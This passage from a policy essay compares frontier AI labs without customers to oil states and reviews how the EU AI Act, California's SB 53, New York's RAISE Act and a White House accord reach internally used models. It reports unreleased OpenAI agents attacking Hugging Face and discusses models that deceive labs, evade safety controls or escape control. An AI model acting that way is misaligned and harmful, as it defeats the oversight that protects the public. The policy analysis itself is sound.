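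But oil states have varied widely in how they treat their people. *The Intelligence Curse* cites research by Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog on Oman and Equatorial Guinea, two autocracies with resource income of just over $8,000 a person. In Oman, child mortality fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant mortality fell only from 263 to 109. Eibl and Hertog attribute such differences to how much rulers fear losing power. Norway did best of all, but it had a stable democracy and honest courts before it found oil.

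In a LessWrong discussion of *The Intelligence Curse*, one reader objected that Norway and the Congo differ in too many ways for the comparison to prove that good institutions explain their different outcomes. Oman and Equatorial Guinea are easier to compare because both were very poor in the 1970s and later had similar resource income, though two countries are still too few to settle the question.

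The comparison works less well for a company. Citizens often can't leave their country, while customers can cancel a subscription in a minute. A lab has never owed schools or pensions to the public, so it can't neglect them when it gets rich. It can only stop providing access to its models and information about them.

Drago and Laine also assume that labs will have customers. In their account, labs become "the new rentiers" by selling AI to companies and governments that use it to replace workers. An oil state also has to please its buyers, but it can ignore its citizens. On this view, a lab could sell well and still contribute to the problem.

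A lab that stopped selling and relied on investors' money would resemble an oil company that is still drilling, with large bills and nothing to sell yet. A lab that relied on trading profits would be closer to an oil state, because it would not need the goodwill of the people it made money from. But trading alone could not plausibly pay a frontier lab's current bills.

The ruler of an oil state usually controls the army and the courts, while a lab has to obey a government that controls them. The comparison would hold fully only if a lab became more powerful than its government. Norway's experience is still relevant to labs because its institutions were working before the oil money came. The equivalent for AI would be to have working laws and auditors before any lab stops needing its customers.

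### The safety that customers do not pay for

Customers are a poor safeguard in some ways. They pay a lab for a model that does their work, and a model that refuses legitimate requests out of caution is less useful to them. Customer concern about Claude's safety was not among the main explanations for Anthropic's slow third quarter.

The need for revenue also pushes labs to release models sooner, and some employees at Anthropic and OpenAI fear that executives will put profit before safety, according to Yeni Şafak. A lab with enough money could spend longer testing its models. Anthropic would have found it much harder to postpone training its next model if it had been short of cash.

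But a lab that stops selling to speed up its research is unlikely to build models more slowly, because it still has rivals, and investors who have given up years of sales will expect it to win. It may build models faster even if it releases them more slowly. Keeping a model internal also doesn't make it safe, as Anthropic said in November 2026 and as the attack on Hugging Face by unreleased OpenAI models showed.

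Stix and colleagues argue that releasing a product gives a company a reason to test it, since faults would damage the company's reputation. So a lab that needs customers has less time before release but more reason to use that time for testing. A lab without customers could spend much longer on tests, but outsiders would need some way to check that it did.

### Which rules reach a model that is never sold

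Several laws and voluntary promises could give outsiders some of the information they now get from release.

| Measure | Does it reach a model that is never sold? | Is it binding? |
|---|---|---|
| Outside evaluators inside the lab | Yes, if the lab shows it to them | No |
| White House accord, September 2026 | Possibly, through an outside auditor | No |
| Stock-market disclosure | Only where it matters to investors | Yes, for listed companies |
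| EU AI Act | Disputed | Yes |
| California's SB 53 | Yes, mostly through confidential reports | Yes |
| New York's RAISE Act | Yes, mostly through confidential reports | Yes, from January 2027 |

Evaluators who work inside a lab could learn the most. In September 2026 Amodei committed Anthropic to admitting them, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. METR has already shown what outsiders can learn when a company cooperates. It investigated the Hugging Face attack and reported that about 700 of some 1,200 OpenAI agents had joined in. But a lab could withdraw such access at any time, and it would lose less by doing so if it had no customers to alarm.

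The White House accord of 29 September has a similar weakness. Trump called it "morally binding", but no court can enforce it. Under the accord, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI agreed to have internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. These measures concern how a company is run, so an auditor could reasonably ask about unreleased models.

Stock-market rules are enforceable and have already produced useful information. In its prospectus and an amendment to it, Anthropic disclosed how much it uses Claude internally and warned that AI might soon dramatically accelerate its progress. But a listed company has to disclose what matters to its investors, which may not include dangers to everyone else. OpenAI isn't listed yet. Alphabet is, but it is so large that a great deal could happen inside Google DeepMind before it significantly affected Alphabet's accounts.

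The EU AI Act is harder to interpret. It covers AI systems that a company puts "into service" as well as those it places on the market, and Stix and colleagues take "into service" to include internal use. They reviewed more than 20 enacted and proposed laws and found that many define "deploy" broadly enough to include a company's own use.

The EU AI Act's main duties for general-purpose models apply to companies that place them on the market. Its introductory text exempts models used only for internal processes that don't affect other people's rights and aren't essential to a product or service for others. Under the same text, the most powerful models should always be covered. A lab that sold nothing in Europe would have a good chance of arguing that the duties didn't apply to it.

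A lab without customers would also face a lower maximum fine. The maximum for developers of general-purpose models is 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. At its third-quarter sales pace, Anthropic could be fined up to about $2 billion. If it had no sales, the limit would be €15 million.

California's SB 53 deals with internal use more directly. A large developer must publish a framework explaining how it manages catastrophic risk from its own use of its models, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) connects this provision with growing concern about models that evade safety controls. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, the developer must also send the state a summary of any assessment of these risks.

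The public won't see those summaries, because SB 53 exempts them from California's public-records law. Officials may therefore learn that a lab has a dangerous internal model without researchers or rivals finding out. *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that this kind of transparency is insufficient. The law also requires each developer to keep the promises in its framework, which the developer writes itself.

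New York's RAISE Act imposes nearly the same duties as California's law but gives officials more control. Under the bill that amended it (New York State Senate, 2026), the state office must approve any schedule for submitting summaries other than every three months, and it may share the summaries with other government bodies. Developers have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California. The governor signed the amendments in March, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The law firm warns that both states' laws could conflict with Trump's order telling federal agencies to challenge state AI rules.

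Both laws define a critical safety incident narrowly. If an unreleased model broke into another company's computers without injuring anyone or causing enormous damage, the lab would generally have to report it only if the model had also deceived the lab in a way that materially increased catastrophic risk. The definition of catastrophic risk covers help with weapons of mass destruction, serious crimes that a model commits without meaningful human oversight, and models that escape control. It mostly leaves out executives using an obedient model to gain political power.

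The fines are small for a frontier lab, given that Anthropic took in $1 million about every eight minutes in the third quarter. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* puts the maximum fine at $1 million per violation in California, and at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones in New York.

A lab that gave up its customers might also escape the duties on internal use. In both states, these duties apply only to a developer that, with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. A lab that stopped selling at the start of 2027 would still be covered that year, but it could be exempt in 2028 while running a far more capable model. Safe Superintelligence could stay below the threshold as long as it sold nothing, however much compute it used. It would still have to report critical safety incidents if it trained a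 model large enough to count as a frontier model.

Google DeepMind would remain covered because of Alphabet's revenue. Anthropic might too, since it earned more than $1 billion in interest in six months, but neither state's definition is clear on whether interest counts as revenue.

Stix and colleagues point out that regulators in other dangerous industries act before anything reaches the market, controlling how companies handle dangerous biological agents and new chemicals. They propose that AI companies write a safety report before using a powerful model internally and share it with government agencies. California could close its own gap by measuring a developer's compute or spending instead of its revenue. SB 53 already requires the state's technology department to recommend each year, starting by January 2027, whether to change the definition so that it applies to "well-resourced" developers.
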